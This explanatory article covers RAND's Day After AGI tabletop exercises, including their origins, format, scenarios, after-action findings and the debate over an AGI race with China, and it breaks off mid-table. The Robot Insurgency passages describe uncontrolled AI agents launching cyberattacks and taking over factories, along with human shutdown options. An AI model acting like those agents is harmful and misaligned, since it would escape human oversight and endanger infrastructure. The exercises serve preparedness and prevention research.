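# RAND's tabletop exercises on the arrival of artificial general intelligence

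## What the exercises are and why RAND began them

In its Day After AGI exercises, the research organization RAND asks current and former US officials, analysts and others what the United States government should do on the day a company or a rival state appears to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs the full range of intellectual tasks at human level or better. The players usually spend two hours as members of a fictional National Security Council, which faces a crisis set about a year in the future and recommends a response to the President. In some scenarios the crisis starts in China or at an American company. In others, people misuse AI, or AI agents operate outside anyone's control. RAND, which often calls the exercises games, runs them on a platform it calls Infinite Potential.

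RAND is a nonprofit that has advised the US government on defense since the 1940s. In December 2023 it launched a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which brought technologists together with diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional experts. Its purpose, according to Mitre and Predd in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, was to work out how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. The Initiative has since become RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which is funded by RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts. In October 2025 RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine exercise scenarios over the previous year and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players a session. The center now says it has run hundreds of exercises.

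Players usually take the roles of officials at a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council. The President takes advice on foreign and military affairs through the Council, and the committee prepares that advice. The National Security Advisor chairs the meeting, where the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury argue about what to recommend before the President decides. RAND asks some groups to drop the roles and speak from their own experience.

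A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to a written crisis. Players don't move pieces on a map or face an opposing team. In the Day After AGI exercises, RAND writes both stages of the crisis beforehand, and although China appears in the scenario, no team plays it. The blog post *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) notes that everyone in this kind of exercise responds as one group, without strategic interaction. It also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who would not have called such an exercise a game. He reserved the word for exercises with at least two separate centers of decision that don't know each other's plans, because only then can the sides misread, bluff or threaten each other.

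Girven says the goal of the exercises is preparedness and expressly rules out prediction. This fits what gaming specialists at RAND have long said about games. William Schwabe wrote in 1994 that a good game yields "increased understanding", and that its output is neither a forecast nor a solution.

### Which AGI, and why plan for it

People who worry about AGI define it differently. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives two competing definitions. The first is a technology that could perform every intellectual task a human can, at human level or better. The second emphasizes an AI's ability to improve rapidly to superhuman levels. Mitre and Predd use a looser definition, human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks.

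How advisers define AGI changes the advice they give in a crisis. Suppose the President hears that a Chinese laboratory has AGI. An adviser who thinks of AGI in terms of breadth may picture a very large new workforce, whose effects will take years to spread through an economy and an army. An adviser who thinks in terms of speed may conclude that there are only weeks to act. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, saw something close to this in six runs of the exercise. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for whoever gets there first, wanted a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

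RAND plans for AGI without settling on a definition of it. Mitre and Predd grant that its timeline, technical approach and consequences are uncertain. They claim only that AI which replaces or exceeds human capabilities is technically credible. They argue that assuming the opposite would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

This argument rests on the difference between two possible losses. The government would lose some afternoons and staff work if it prepared for AGI that never came, but the loss could be enormous if AGI came and nobody had thought about it. The argument requires no estimate of the odds beyond the judgment that they are not negligible. For the same reason, it supports only preparation that takes little money or effort and carries little risk. A plan that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or that alarmed Beijing, would need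 a better estimate behind it. The argument easily justifies a two-hour exercise that requires no homework from its players, but it is less clear that it justifies everything the players ask for.

Smith and colleagues draw on a 1996 essay by the policy scholar Edward Parson to explain why RAND chose a game over a study. In this view, gaming helps when analysts do not yet know which factors in a problem matter or how they affect one another. Analysts would already need to know those relationships to build a model, but a group of experienced people who must agree on advice will reveal some of them, because each has to say what the advice depends on. RAND therefore kept the exercise short enough to repeat many times with different people.

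RAND wants to learn three things from each exercise. The first is what the players were trying to make sense of and what information they looked for, which RAND calls key issues. The second is which capabilities, or means of acting or knowing, they wished they had. The third is which playbooks, or plans written in advance for a particular kind of crisis, they found missing. Each answer points to work that somebody could do before a crisis. For example, if players cannot agree on a response because they cannot tell who launched an attack, the government has a reason to get better at identifying attackers.

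### The case for planning through crises

The exercises are based on a belief about how governments behave. Smith and colleagues take it from *Riding the Coming Wave*, a 2025 working paper by Joel Predd that argues for contingency plans. AGI could have very large effects, on anything from economic growth to military power, but nobody can say what form they will take. The US government is therefore unlikely to rely mainly on policy made in advance, and its policy will more probably evolve in response to crises and particular incidents. Officials cannot choose the incident, but they can decide beforehand who would do what, and with which tools, if something like it occurred.

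*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), an essay for the *Foreign Affairs* website, supports the belief with recent history. George W. Bush's administration planned to reduce American commitments abroad, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, reversed the plan. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world pulled the United States back in. The Biden administration wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that it could concentrate on China, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that in each case policymakers could foresee many of the forces at work but mostly had not planned for the hardest forms those forces might take, so they had to scramble to respond.

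The history shows that events overtake presidents, but it is harder to show that a plan would have helped, because the real crisis will differ from the one the plan imagined. RAND's best answer is the no-regret action, a step worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis turns out to be. Players who could not tell whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had attacked the United States could still agree on hardening the cyberdefenses of power and water systems. Such steps need some lead time. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page, a common finding of the center's research is that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it.

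One objection to the exercises is that preparing for a crisis may crowd out efforts to prevent it. Training for the aftermath in a sense accepts that the crisis will happen. Officials who believe that policy will come through crises could also help make that true, because the belief gives them a respectable reason to put off a difficult rule until something goes wrong. For some of the events in RAND's scenarios, waiting would be a mistake. If AI agents spread through the world's computer systems beyond anyone's control, a good response plan may be much less useful than not having released them.

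RAND has a partial reply. Predd's claim is about what is likely to happen in Washington, and one can accept it while wishing that Washington were different. The center also studies prevention, including what safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system, and the exercises address prevention to some extent. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, about a massive cyberattack, players had to say how they would prevent another such attack, and in some runs RAND asked them to "backcast", or work backward from the crisis to what might have averted or softened it.

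But only in some runs. The original Day After exercises, thirty years earlier, gave prevention a step of its own.

### The earlier Day After exercises

The method dates from the end of the Cold War, when the US Air Force wanted to know what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to survey what they called the Washington policy support community: the staff, officers, consultants, analysts and journalists who shape the options that reach a President. They considered other methods, but a literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire could not have used a random sample, and its percentages would have looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another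 playing a new nuclear power, because each game might have developed differently, making it impossible to compare the groups' choices. The exercises therefore have no opposing team, which lets many groups face the same problem.

Instead, they built an exercise with three steps. Groups of six to twelve acted as advisers to the President, in a session modeled on the meeting officials hold just before the National Security Council convenes. In the first step, "The Day Of", they dealt with a critical change in the nuclear status quo. In the second, "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The third, "The Day Before", was set months or years earlier, and the group considered what policies might make the scenario less likely, or less terrible if it happened. Each step ended with a decision memo to the President.

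The four scenarios were a loss of central control over the former Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia between two states not closely allied with the United States. At least one exercise was attended by each of 239 people. The groups tended to favor military engagement in the Middle East and Korea, with a strong preference for conventional weapons, and to stay out of the other two conflicts. Millot and colleagues had picked the participants by hand and made no statistical claim about the results. They believed they had found the major schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington in the near future, which is a more defensible claim to base on such a sample.

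Although the 1993 exercises centered on the use of nuclear weapons, many participants concluded that US policy should concentrate on keeping such situations from becoming possible. So rehearsing a disaster can turn people toward preventing it. But this is weaker support for the AGI exercises than it seems, because the 1993 players had to spend a whole step thinking about the day before. A two-turn exercise without such a backcasting step gives players less of a push toward prevention.

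RAND next applied the method to information warfare, a subject that resembles AI more closely. The Pentagon had set up a board on information warfare in January 1995, when few people agreed on what the term covered. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) used the Day After exercise to explore attacks through computer networks on the systems that move a country's money, electricity and aircraft. They report running it six times between January and June 1995, but their table of sessions lists seven dates, starting with February 9. More than 170 people took part, beginning with RAND's own researchers and working up to four-star officers and chief executives. The team revised the exercise as it went.

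The scenario was a conflict around the year 2000 in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and attacked the information systems of the United States and its allies. RAND had also considered a Chinese move against Taiwan, but chose the Persian Gulf because senior players would find it familiar and credible. The designers acknowledged that they had packed the scenario with the more severe cyber threats they had come across.

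The players ran into some of the same problems that come up in the Day After AGI exercises. They could not easily tell an attack from an accident, or say who was behind it. They wanted somebody in the White House to be in charge. They broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defense, and some doubted that it could be done at all in a crisis. Whether a shutdown was possible came up again in 2025, in a RAND scenario in which AI agents took over factories.

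Molander and colleagues found no consensus on how grave the threat was, but players almost invariably came to see it as graver as the exercise went on. The three researchers had likewise seen more hard problems the more time they spent on the subject. This may be because the players were learning, since the subject was new to most senior officials and two or three hours is enough to learn something. But a scenario that concentrates the worst threats in a single week would also be expected to alarm them. The exercise could not separate the two effects, which matters for any later exercise whose players come out more alarmed than they went in.

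Smith and colleagues say the AGI exercises "drew inspiration" from this earlier work. The exercises keep its format of advisers, an absent President and a worsening crisis. RAND's purpose has shifted somewhat since 1993, from mainly finding out what policymakers in Washington thought to listing what the government lacks.

### The published reports

RAND's reports from the AGI exercises and closely related ones, by date of publication:

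- **October 14, 2025:** Predd and colleagues on Two Moonshots, six runs in which China starts a crash program for AGI and a US company says it already has it.
- **October 22, 2025:** Smith and colleagues on Robot Insurgency, four runs of a cyberattack that turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents.
- **April 6, 2026:** Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.
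- **June 24, 2026:** Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, on what business and civil society can do about AI risks, drawing on five tabletop exercises as well as interviews and a literature review.
- **July 1, 2026:** Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

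## How a session is designed and run

Every Day After AGI exercise begins with a question RAND wants to answer. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues wanted to know how the US government should prepare for large cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state controls the agents or nobody does. They put both possibilities into one scenario because an AI that escaped human control would run on computer networks and, at least at first, have to act through them. They gave more weight to loss of control. Nobody knows what form it would take, but people often describe the potential damage as very large.

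Whatever the topic, RAND looks for key issues, capabilities and playbooks in the players' discussion. It plans to judge policies only after it has run one scenario enough times to look for trends. For now, RAND can learn as much from a group that gives the President poor advice as from one that gives good advice, provided the players explain what their advice depends on.

### Writing the crisis

RAND wants each scenario to be an acute crisis for national or economic security, so that players don't put off a decision. The scenario should also mark a step toward a future transformed by AI, so that players don't treat the event as an ordinary hack or trade dispute.

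The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months after the day of play. RAND chose this short interval because AI improves quickly and because it wanted to explore a crisis that could come soon. The interval is sometimes even shorter. The Robot Insurgency runs began in spring 2025, and their crisis was set in late 2025 or early 2026, at most a year ahead.

Facilitators tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much, that today's vulnerabilities remain, and that the tone of national politics is the same, unless the scenario specifies otherwise. This reduces the need for briefing, since a former Treasury official, for example, already knows what the Treasury can do. It also stops players from assuming that somebody has fixed the problem in the meantime, which matters because the exercise is meant to find out what the government lacks.

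This assumption makes the exercise somewhat less realistic. A year in which AI leaps ahead would probably also change how companies, armies and the players' own staffs use it, and the exercise mostly leaves those changes out. The assumption also becomes outdated. Robot Insurgency is set in early 2026, which has passed, so anyone who runs it now has to move the date and then check which of the weaknesses in the scenario still exist.

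### Players and roles

A session has 10 to 16 players. RAND schedules one only when it is confident that at least 10 people with varied professional backgrounds will attend.

For Robot Insurgency, the team started its list of officials with people whose current or last government office had done a good deal of work on AI policy. It added agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect, and invited people from the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Then it took recommendations from the people it had already invited and from RAND's AI policy experts. It also approached policymakers who had taken an interest in AI even though their latest job had little to do with it. The analysts came from RAND, universities and think tanks, and the team picked them for their knowledge of AI and its security implications.

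RAND mixed technical experts with people who had no technical background because a real crisis meeting would probably include both. Recruiting by recommendation is quick, but it tends to reach people who already take AI seriously.

The players then get their roles, and RAND asks them for what it calls light role-play. The player in the Treasury Secretary's seat, for example, represents the Treasury's interests and responsibilities but isn't bound by them, and doesn't have to imitate the present secretary or any earlier one. This makes disagreements between departments part of the discussion. It also lets players abandon their department's position when they think it is wrong, which a real secretary might find harder to do, so their advice may be more flexible than the advice a President would get.

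The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. In this role, a researcher can ask a quiet player for an opinion, cut off a digression, or insist on a recommendation without making the players step out of the fiction. But the role also carries authority, so if the facilitator spends 20 minutes on China and five on terrorism, the players may conclude that China is the important issue, and the notes will then show a group preoccupied with China. A careful facilitator asks questions that don't reveal an opinion.

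### Turn 1

A subject-matter expert opens the first turn by briefing the players on the crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and information the public would also have. The players ask questions about the facts. The facilitator then leads them through what the crisis means for national security, what the government should try to achieve, what it could do, and what might follow from each choice.

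Players receive courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs, as real officials would for a meeting at this level. In Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems to contain the cyberattack, and military options against states that might be behind it. Providing these options saves time and gives every group the same choices to debate.

Giving players options also affects what they argue about. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and asked how it might switch off only the riskiest systems. RAND's list of desired capabilities therefore includes a targeted shutdown. The players reached this useful finding by criticizing an idea the scenario had given them. A group that had to invent its own options might never have discussed shutdowns, or might have spent the whole turn on something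 RAND hadn't thought of. Players can still add ideas, as they did later in the scenario, when they brainstormed ways to attack the AI agents.

RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, using what it learned from earlier sessions to sharpen the discussion, much as it had revised its information warfare exercise in 1995. The changes probably improved later sessions, but the four groups did not respond to exactly the same text, so a small difference between an early group and a late one may come from the wording.

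The turn ends when the players recommend a way forward to the President.

### Turn 2, and looking back

The expert then briefs the players on what has happened since. Usually the crisis has worsened, though sometimes it has only changed in an unexpected way. The players ask questions, argue and make recommendations again.

RAND's scenarios use the second turn in different ways. In Robot Insurgency, a week has passed and the players learn who carried out the attack, which settles the main argument of turn 1. In Two Moonshots, the scenario that Predd and colleagues describe, the news about China's AGI program is followed by a request for help from an American company, so the players face a domestic problem as well as a foreign one. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran with the same method, the government began with some leverage over the company whose AI model criminals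 were misusing. It lost that leverage in turn 2, when an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download.

RAND writes turn 2 in advance, so the players' recommendations in turn 1 can't change it. A group that wanted to shut down half the country's robots gets the same briefing as a group that wanted to wait. This keeps the groups comparable, as it did in 1993. Millot and colleagues also had a practical reason to avoid a two-sided game then, because running one would have kept the researchers too busy to observe the players. Players learn how they react to bad news, but they never find out whether their advice would have worked.

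At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first recommendations. This is most revealing when turn 2 has answered a question that was open in turn 1. Players who recommended a military move against China, and then learn that no state launched the attack, can see the harm their certainty would have done. But hindsight makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. A facilitator can ask directly whether a recommendation was sensible given what the players knew at the time, which is a better test.

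Some runs also include a backcast, in which players discuss prevention. In two such runs of Robot Insurgency, players discussed building shutdown switches into a wide range of networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and questioned whether the government could feasibly work with so many companies. The backcast is useful because these drawbacks are easier to see when players consider installing millions of switches in peacetime than in the middle of an attack, when a switch seems obviously desirable. However, it leaves less time for the rest of the two-hour session.

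### What two hours can hold

Other exercises require much more of their players than two hours without preparation. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, draws on a full-day exercise that the think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. RAND's own *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes a tabletop exercise with a preparation session followed by one or two days of work by 12 to 24 participants.

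The short format suits senior people, who can more easily spare an afternoon than two days. Repeating the short exercise with many groups also helps RAND avoid mistaking one group's preoccupation for a general concern. One group may spend a whole day worrying about satellites only because a participant used to work on them, but if six groups raise the same worry independently, it is more likely to come from the problem itself, or at least from the scenario.

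In a two-hour session, each of the 13 participants would have about nine minutes to speak if they shared the time equally and spent none of it on briefings. That is enough to state a position and answer an objection, but not to work through the details of a plan. Participants also can't leave to find out whether a proposal is legal or how many factories it would stop.

Gaps in players' knowledge can still be useful to RAND. When a player doesn't know whether the government can shut down a fleet of delivery robots, RAND records the question, which somebody could answer before a crisis. The lack of preparation is also partly realistic, since officials may have no chance to study before a real crisis, although real secretaries have staffs who can look things up overnight. The short exercise is therefore better for collecting questions than for answering them, and a government that wanted to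 test a detailed plan would need a longer one.

### From the notes to a list of needs

A dedicated notetaker follows the discussion and listens for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Players mention some of these explicitly, as when they ask for a particular tool, and imply others through what they struggle with. Afterward, RAND analysts who watched the session review the notes, compare them with notes from other runs of the scenario, and write an after-action report.

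If a player in turn 1 of Robot Insurgency said, "We can't decide anything until we know whether this was China," the notetaker would record the doubt and what depends on it. In the actual runs, players wanted to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. The government could hardly do both at once.

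The analysts found this argument in all four runs and made it the first key issue in their report: who did this, and was China involved? They treat each key issue as a sign that the government needs certain information or analysis. Here it needed faster attribution, meaning a quicker way to identify the attacker. The report's list of capabilities therefore includes a reliable way to find the origin or owner of an AI agent. RAND groups this with a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, as parts of a broader ability to analyze AI models and cyberattacks rapidly.

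No playbook deals with attribution alone. The closest is a plan for quickly organizing international cooperation, which the players wanted whether the attacker was a hostile state or a rogue AI. A single doubt can therefore contribute to several entries in the list of needs, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean that the players had many separate problems.

RAND withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1, and predictably, every group asked about it. They said they asked because the responses they favored for different attackers were incompatible. A somewhat better guess about the attacker might not be enough to choose between those responses, so the players also looked for no-regret actions.

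Several players asked outright for investment in attribution, so the analysts had little to infer in this case. Elsewhere they inferred more. When players wanted to know how to shut down only the riskiest machines, the analysts concluded that the government would need to know which machines were in use, have a way to work with their makers, and perhaps have switches and manual backups inside the machines. These conclusions are reasonable but partly the analysts' own. It therefore matters whether RAND writes in an after-action report that players "requested" something or that their discussion "implied" it.

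An item can make the list of capabilities without being raised by a majority of groups. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, but the list still includes secure communications. This is sensible if the aim is to collect ideas, since one person may see what everyone else has missed, but it means the list is not a ranking of what most players wanted.

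Players can also produce a playbook without agreeing on a plan. Two groups debated whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, and neither reached a consensus. But both agreed that the government would need to tell the public something, and RAND recorded a need for public messaging plans.

Smith and colleagues propose using the results in later exercises. Players might get the rapid attribution that earlier groups asked for, or a draft playbook to criticize. This would be a much stronger test than asking more groups what they want. If a group knows who the attacker is and still can't agree on what to do, better attribution would not have solved its problem.

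### How many sessions RAND has run

In October 2025, Girven reported 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours. In the two-hour format, that comes to about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players a run, which is consistent with RAND's range of ten to 16. The groups in the published reports are slightly smaller. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players in total, an average of 12.5, and the ten Viral Uplift runs that Shenk and colleagues describe averaged about 12.

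Fewer than 700 people may have filled the 700 seats, since some players may have come more than once. In the 1993 nuclear exercises, 239 people filled 345 seats across the four scenarios.

Girven names three of the nine scenarios: Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. He says the crises range from economic disruption and "cyber-shock" to rogue AI agents and geopolitical flashpoints. Viral Uplift, which RAND published in April 2026, may be another of the nine, or RAND may have written it after Girven's count. The European scenario is closely related, but Shamir and colleagues do not present it as one of the nine.

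The "hundreds" of games cited on RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page in 2026 are harder to reconcile with Girven's count. At the first year's pace of one a week, RAND would have reached only about 100 by the autumn of 2026. Either it has sped up a great deal, or the larger figure includes other kinds of exercise. Far fewer runs are publicly documented. Even if all ten Viral Uplift runs took place before October 2025, the three after-action reports on the US scenarios would cover only 20 of the first 52 runs.

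## When China races for AGI and a US company says it has it

The Two Moonshots scenario begins with US intelligence agencies reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash program to develop AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, the players learn that a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI. The company wants direct support from the US government.

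After turn 1, the players can still treat the race as one between two governments, each choosing how fast to go. In turn 2, a US company may have reached AGI before the US government has made that choice. Officials then have to decide what to do about a technology they don't own and may not understand, while the Chinese program continues.

In the scenario, China puts a large but not absurd sum into a single program. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report on the game theory of the race, cites a forecast of $200 billion a year in private AI investment, which is about as much as China spends.

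### Are the claims true?

The players had to judge whether AGI was close, as Beijing's 12-month schedule implied, and whether it had already arrived, as the US company said.

Officials can't inspect a system that China has yet to build, but they can ask what the program would need. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), an economic model of AGI competition, estimates that a data center takes 15 months to five and a half years to build, and a chip factory two and a half to six and a half years. So most of the $200 billion could not become new computing capacity within the year. China would have to rely on chips and buildings it already had or could buy, on better methods, or on theft. These limits don't rule out the schedule, but they give intelligence analysts specific things to look for.

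The scenario also assumes that Beijing wants AGI this badly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined the question in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). According to the paper, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. A real report of a Chinese moonshot would therefore describe a change of policy, and officials would want strong evidence for it.

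The company's claim is easier to check because the system exists. But the company has a reason to exaggerate because it is asking for help, and it knows far more about the system than the government does. Even an honest test would show only that the system had crossed a particular threshold, and whether that threshold amounts to AGI depends on the definition.

Expert advice might not settle the matter. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays written for RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A President who consulted both in 2025 would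 have heard estimates more than a decade apart. Brundage's wording does suggest a way for an official to test a claim, which is to give the system a wide range of real jobs and compare the results and the cost with human work.

Officials who believe a false claim may spend a great deal of money and alarm Beijing needlessly, while those who dismiss a true one lose time they may not be able to make up. The players therefore wanted the government to understand frontier AI, at home and abroad, well enough to judge such claims itself.

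### What is holding the companies back?

Players who wanted to help American companies had to decide what the companies lacked. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

The right help depends on the turn. In turn 1, the problem is reaching AGI. By turn 2, if the company's claim is true, it has AGI and needs enough chips and electricity to run a great many copies, because one copy of a system that can do any office job won't change an economy or an army. Money and electricity may matter more than in turn 1, and new training data may matter less.

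Time limits how much these measures could help. Even with relaxed energy rules, new power plants would take time to build, and Sytsma's figures suggest that a data center begun on the day of the crisis would open after China's deadline. Of the remedies the players discussed, the government could probably provide data the fastest.

It is also the most dangerous one to provide. Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. He also notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. If Washington puts classified data on a company's network and Chinese hackers get in, it will have helped China's AGI effort as well as the American one. The hackers might also steal the AI model, which would end the American lead. This is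 a strong reason to make better security a condition of any support.

### How beliefs turned into advice

The players then debated exactly how the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI first. Predd and colleagues report that players' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but weaken strategic and crisis stability between the two countries. Relations are stable in this sense when neither country has much reason to strike first or escalate a crisis.

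Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Others emphasized safety and were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China that would make people safer in the long run.

| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
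| The companies lack money | Capital investment | The government pays for a claim nobody has verified |
| The companies lack electricity | Looser energy regulations | New power and data centers come too late |
| The companies lack data | Access to sensitive or classified data | China steals the data, the model or both |
| Being first brings a lasting advantage | A more aggressive response that bypasses normal procedures | Officials act before anyone has checked the premise |
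| Falling behind China is the greater danger | Action against China's program, or a faster American one | The two powers move closer to conflict |
| AGI itself is the greater danger | An understanding with China | The United States gives up an advantage and China cheats |

A player may believe both that AGI would give its owner a lasting lead and that a rushed AGI could kill a great many people. That player has the hardest choice at the table, because each belief supports a recommendation that looks reckless in light of the other.

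Players who think they have only weeks may also choose coercive options because they are quick, regardless of their merits. An official can propose sabotage or a new trade restriction the same day, while data centers take years to build and agreements between rivals usually take years too. Brundage points out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown why they needed one. In May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders took a small step before any such crisis over AI by telling their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

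### The case for a lasting lead

The usual argument for a decisive first-mover advantage is that if AGI can do what human experts do, it can do AI research. CNAS (2025) describes how such a system might modify its own algorithms and architecture. Each improvement would make it better at improving itself, so its abilities could grow fast enough to surpass every human at everything, possibly before anyone noticed. A rival that started six months behind would fall further behind every month, even if it copied everything the leader had been doing six months earlier.

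This doesn't happen in most industries. Rivals imitate the leader, hire its staff and buy similar machines, so the lead shrinks. Sytsma built a model to work out when AGI would follow the same pattern. It tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap can affect the others. For example, wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, and the income from that use pays for more chips. If these effects are strong enough to keep the gaps growing, the leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage.

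Sytsma first gave the leader the same six-month head start in several imaginary worlds. The leader pulled away rapidly where AI improved itself, but the follower caught up where progress stalled. The leader also pulled away in a world without self-improving AI, because it learned so much from using AI widely and bought so much hardware with the profits.

The next step was to simulate 4,000 races with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of them the two economies returned to balance, and that share hardly changed whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made extreme outcomes more common. The leader's income was 100 times the follower's after 20 years in 39 percent of races with a three-month head start and slow-moving capital, and in 62 percent of those with a two-year head start and fast-moving capital. About 96 percent of these extreme cases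 involved AI that sped up its own improvement.

The percentages count combinations of assumptions, so 62 percent is not the probability that the loser of the race is ruined. Sytsma chose very wide ranges for the assumptions because there was little evidence to narrow them. An AGI worker could be as productive as a human or 16 times as productive. The effect of experience on AI quality could be zero or overwhelming. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly, works reliably and never escapes control, all of which favor whoever gets it first.

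Players in Two Moonshots naturally ask how many months ahead China would be, but based on the model, they would learn more by asking whether Chinese AI had begun to speed up its own development. That may not be clear until late. Sytsma found that a follower gains most by acting while the gap is small, and that a lead built on self-improving AI is hard to stop once established, so officials would have to act when they had the least evidence that they needed to.

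### The case against

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. An AGI could beat human commanders by making better decisions or making them faster, but Weisiger sees limits to both.

Better decisions help less in war than in most activities because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. The German army that defeated France in 1940 could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood its plan sooner, even though the plan looks brilliant in hindsight. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger thinks superior intelligence would help most in cyberattacks. Even there, an AGI has no reliable way into a computer that its owners have disconnected from outside networks.

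Speed has limits too, because armies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple nets. A machine that gives one army a large advantage becomes the other army's first target, so the owner of AGI would have to keep replacing expensive equipment and could advance only as fast as its factories allowed. Military victory also doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

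Weisiger considers nuclear weapons the most obvious constraint. If weapons are easier to hide than to find, and a single one that gets through can do intolerable damage, no sensible leader would try to disarm a nuclear power by force. James Fearon makes a similar case in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep systems off the network.

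A believer in AGI can reply that a superhuman intelligence might be able to find hidden weapons, and a precedent from past wars can't rule that out. But the attacker would need to be confident of finding all the weapons, and it would have to risk its own cities on an untested system. Weisiger and Fearon need to show only that a rational leader would refuse that risk, and I think the evidence from the nuclear age mostly supports them.

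More generally, CNAS argues that a country with AGI still has to turn it into wealth and power, which requires the system to do particular valuable jobs at a lower cost than the alternatives. Sometimes the country may not be able to turn AGI into wealth and power at all.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Sytsma writes about income, while Weisiger and Fearon write mainly about war. Fearon's argument implies that a country with a hundredth of its rival's income could still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. Players who ask whether AGI brings a lasting advantage should therefore say what kind. There is a fairly strong case that it would bring a lasting economic advantage if AI speeds up its own improvement, but only a weak case that it would let a country disarm or conquer a nuclear rival.

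Nuclear deterrence also matters for proposals to act against China's program. American nuclear weapons would protect the United States from a Chinese AGI, but China has nuclear weapons too, so an American attack on Chinese laboratories would be extremely dangerous.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The two governments may end up racing even if both would prefer a careful pace. The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, explains why. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have done better if both had stayed silent.

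Abraham and colleagues apply this to two countries, each of which chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*. The other still receives a smaller payoff *B*, because it can use the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger of a catastrophe.

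The report uses only symbols, so the numbers in this example are invented. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 2, the slower country has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the shared danger reduces the payoff by 1.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
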